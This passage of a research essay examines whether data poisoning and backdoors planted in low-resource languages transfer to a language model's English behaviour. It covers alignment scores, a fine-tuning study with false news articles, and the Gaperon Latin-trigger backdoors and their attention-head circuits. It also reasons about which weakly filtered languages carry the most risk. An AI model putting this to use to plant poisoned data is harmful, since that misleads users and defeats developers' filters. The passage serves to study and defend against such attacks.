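| Italian | 0.64 | −0.49 | −0.04 |
| Dutch | 0.64 | −0.41 | −0.03 |
| Japanese | 0.66 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Korean | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.01 |

The neurons clearly matter, but the pattern is hard to interpret. The smallest drops were in the two languages that merged least with English. Perhaps Llama relies less on the shared region to answer Korean questions, in which case poisoned Korean data might also affect only its Korean answers. Or the neurons found for Dutch and Italian, most of which were not specific to those languages, may also serve other functions the model needs.

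### How closely a language aligns with English

Tezuka and Inoue tested no low-resource languages, but there is a simple measure that works for them too. Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, take about 100 sentences in English and their translations, and check whether each sentence's vector is closer to that of its own translation than to any other:

alignment = share of pairs i for which c(i,i) > c(i,j) and c(i,i) > c(j,i) for every other j

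Here c(i,j) is the similarity between sentence i in one language and sentence j in the other. The score is the fraction of sentence pairs that pass. Across nine models trained mostly on English, the score had an average correlation of 0.90 with benchmark results in each language. The languages a model handles badly are therefore mostly those it aligns badly with English.

Alignment also depends on the amount of training text. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares small models that were each trained on a single language. Even these models arranged sentences in similar patterns, and the similarity grew as the training text increased from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. But four low-resource languages, Swahili, Amharic, Tagalog and Northern Uzbek, aligned with English about as well as high-resource languages did.

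It is also not certain that alignment causes transfer. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) reports that alignment was a much better predictor than linguistic similarity of how well examples in one language helped a model with a task in another. But *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports that deliberately increasing alignment did not reliably improve transfer in encoder models. Good alignment may partly be a sign that a model has learned a language well.

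Poison in a small language also has to travel towards English, and transfer can be lopsided, as it was between Hindi and English in Gemma. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, estimated how much 38 languages help one another in pretraining:

transfer score = (2d − b) / d

Here d is the number of tokens a model trained on one language needs to reach a given accuracy at predicting text in that language. The total a model needs to reach the same accuracy when half its tokens are in a second language is b. If d is 42 billion and b is 84 billion, the second language neither helped nor hurt, and the score is 0. If b is 63 billion, the score is 0.5.

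English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, but it gained less from other languages than they gained from it. Urdu and Pashto had negative scores with all the others. Pairs that shared a script averaged −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs that did not, which fits the script effects in the translation experiment. These scores measure how quickly a model learns to predict ordinary text, so a single planted claim could still transfer between two languages that score badly.

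### False news planted in small languages

The closest experiment used false news instead of a backdoor. In *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, Lu and Koehn (2024) had GPT-4o write 100 true articles and 20 false ones about each of 100 news stories. They translated the false articles into four large languages and four that they class as low-resource: Javanese, Urdu, Hausa and Armenian. For each language, they fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3 8B on the false articles in that language and the true articles in English.

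At least 20 of 100 English questions about the false claims produced answers that repeated them, whatever language the false articles were in. When the articles and the questions were in two different large languages, the number often exceeded 40. A model trained only on the true articles repeated almost none. The false claims spread less to English from languages less similar to it. The Hausa result is unclear because the paper also reports that false news in Hausa appeared in at most 11 answers in any other language, which contradicts the minimum of 20 for English.

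False claims can therefore transfer from a low-resource language to English, but apparently less easily than from a high-resource one. The test conditions favored transfer. One in six articles was false, and the true English articles covered the same events, which may have helped the model connect the two. In the sample question about a museum exhibition, the model was even asked what "controversial discovery" people had made there. Poison scattered through web text would have few of these advantages.

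Attempts to remove the false claims suggest that the model did not store each one in a single place shared by both languages. Training the model to unlearn the claims in the language of the false articles cut false answers in that language by 97% but increased them by 11% in English. Unlearning in both languages at once removed nearly all the false answers. A developer who finds poisoned data in Hausa would therefore need to test the fix in English too.

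Facts don't transfer fully in the other direction either. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes a model whose training data mentioned certain people and things only in English. When asked about them in Persian, the model could retrieve only some of what it had learned, with a transfer score of 39.9%.

### What the Gaperon triggers reuse

The Latin triggers in the *Gaperon* models are a rare opportunity to study the internals of a backdoor planted in pretraining. The developers used 25,600 poisoned samples for each of the two triggers, about 100 times the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Each sample appeared once in training. *Gaperon* reports success rates ranging from 89.6% for the German trigger in the smallest model to 99.3% for the French trigger in the largest.

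*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examines models of all three sizes, with roughly 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, to find out whether the triggers work through the components that normally control the output language. It focuses on attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one position in the text to another.

The team ran each model on English text with a fake Latin trigger, then replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger. If this made a French continuation more likely, the head was helping to carry the trigger's effect. To find the heads that normally control language, the team did the same with French and English text and no trigger. It then compared the ten most influential heads from each test, using the Jaccard index:

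J = shared heads / (20 − shared heads)

The overlap index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, meaning three to six of the ten heads were the same, whereas chance would give less than 0.01. The triggers therefore seem to work partly through ordinary language components. Disabling the shared heads disrupted German both with and without the trigger, but had little effect on French in the two larger models. The team suspects that these models had other ways to process French because they were trained on so much French text.

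The overlap between the heads for the French trigger and those for the German trigger also grew with model size, from 0.18 to 0.33 and then 0.43. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, found a similar trend with a method that breaks a model's vectors into simpler features. Some features responded to both triggers in 13 of the 27 layers that could be compared in the 8-billion-parameter model, but in none of 10 layers in the smallest model. Larger models may therefore process similar backdoors in more similar ways, though this is a narrow test because both triggers are Latin phrases that switch the language.

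In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the effect of the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. The trigger's signal was present in much of the middle and later layers, but a classifier trained to tell French from English still labelled the text English there. The last layer then turned the signal into French words. A defence that looked for signs of French in the middle layers would miss the signal.

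Antoun and colleagues also ran early tests of the German backdoor planted in Apertus. They could not trigger it reliably and think there were probably too few examples.

These backdoors may be a poor guide to others, because a bilingual model already has components for switching languages. A backdoor that inserts a false claim about a company has to change the content of an answer, not just its language, and one that makes a model help with dangerous requests has to overcome safety training. Kulumba and colleagues warn against assuming that such backdoors work through the same mechanism. German is also a poor stand-in for a low-resource language. It made up less than 1% of the training data, but the total was 2 to 4 trillion tokens, so German could still have had tens of billions, far more than a low-resource language could supply.

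### What predicts ordinary abilities

Researchers have compared more languages on ordinary abilities than on backdoors. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models the same school mathematics problems in 15 languages and estimated the effects of several factors at once. A one-standard-deviation increase in model size multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about six. The same increase in a language's web text, measured on a logarithmic scale, roughly doubled the odds, and greater grammatical distance from English cut them by about a fifth. A model with 32 billion parameters did about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion in English.

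The gap between high- and low-resource languages was smaller in larger models and in models that reasoned before answering. Size did not reduce the penalty for grammatical distance. If backdoors follow the same pattern, scaling up would increase their transfer from low-resource languages more than from languages whose grammar is very different from that of English.

That assumption is doubtful. A correct answer in Marathi shows that a model can use its abilities in Marathi, even though it probably learned many of them in English. Poison in Marathi would have to transfer in the opposite direction, from Marathi to English. The factors also explained 92% of the differences between languages but only 23% of the differences in how particular models did in particular languages, so even for mathematics they are a poor guide to which model will do unusually well or badly in a given language.

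### Weak filters and weak carriers

If a model aligns a low-resource language well with English, what it learns from text in that language should transfer to English fairly easily. If the model has learned the language badly, poisoned text in that language may have little effect on other languages, or may never teach the behaviour at all.

A quality classifier tends to do badly in a language such as Irish if its encoder was trained on little text in that language, and a language model trained on little Irish text will probably link Irish poorly to English. Both weaknesses may therefore tend to occur in the same languages, those with little text available.

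Weaker transfer to English could offset weaker filtering in a small language. Suppose, hypothetically, that filters miss 5% of planted documents in a large language and 25% in a small one, but each surviving document in the small language has only a tenth of the effect on English. On average, a document planted in the small language would then have half the effect of one planted in the large language (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, against 0.05). Real backdoors may need a minimum number of documents, in which case the two effects wouldn't simply multiply.

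If this is right, the greatest risk to English speakers comes from languages that models handle well but that have weak filters. Korean and Ukrainian may have been examples in the first Apertus models. A small language with a large relative in the same script might also pose this risk, because a model could learn much of it from the relative.

Better models could remove whatever protection weak transfer provides, as the jump in Thai transfer from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o suggests. Developers still train on web archives from 2013, so a planted page that has no effect on English in today's models might affect it in a later model trained on the same archive. But better encoders also improve filters, and *Apertus 1.5* extended quality filtering to 100 languages within a year. Nobody knows whether transfer or filtering will improve faster for the smallest languages.

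Researchers could test the inference by measuring the attack success rate in English when the same number of poisoned documents survive filtering in each language. They could plant a different harmless false fact in each of several languages in one pretraining run, then swap the facts between languages in a second run in case some are easier to learn. They would first need to check that the model repeats each fact in the language they planted it in, because otherwise a success rate of zero in English could mean that the model never learned the fact.

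They could then compare each language's English rate with its filter retention rate and its alignment score. The alignment scores would come from Kargaran and colleagues, who assembled matching Bible verses for 1,401 combinations of language and script. If the inference is correct, the English rate should rise with alignment, and the languages whose filters let through the most poison should mostly have low English rates.
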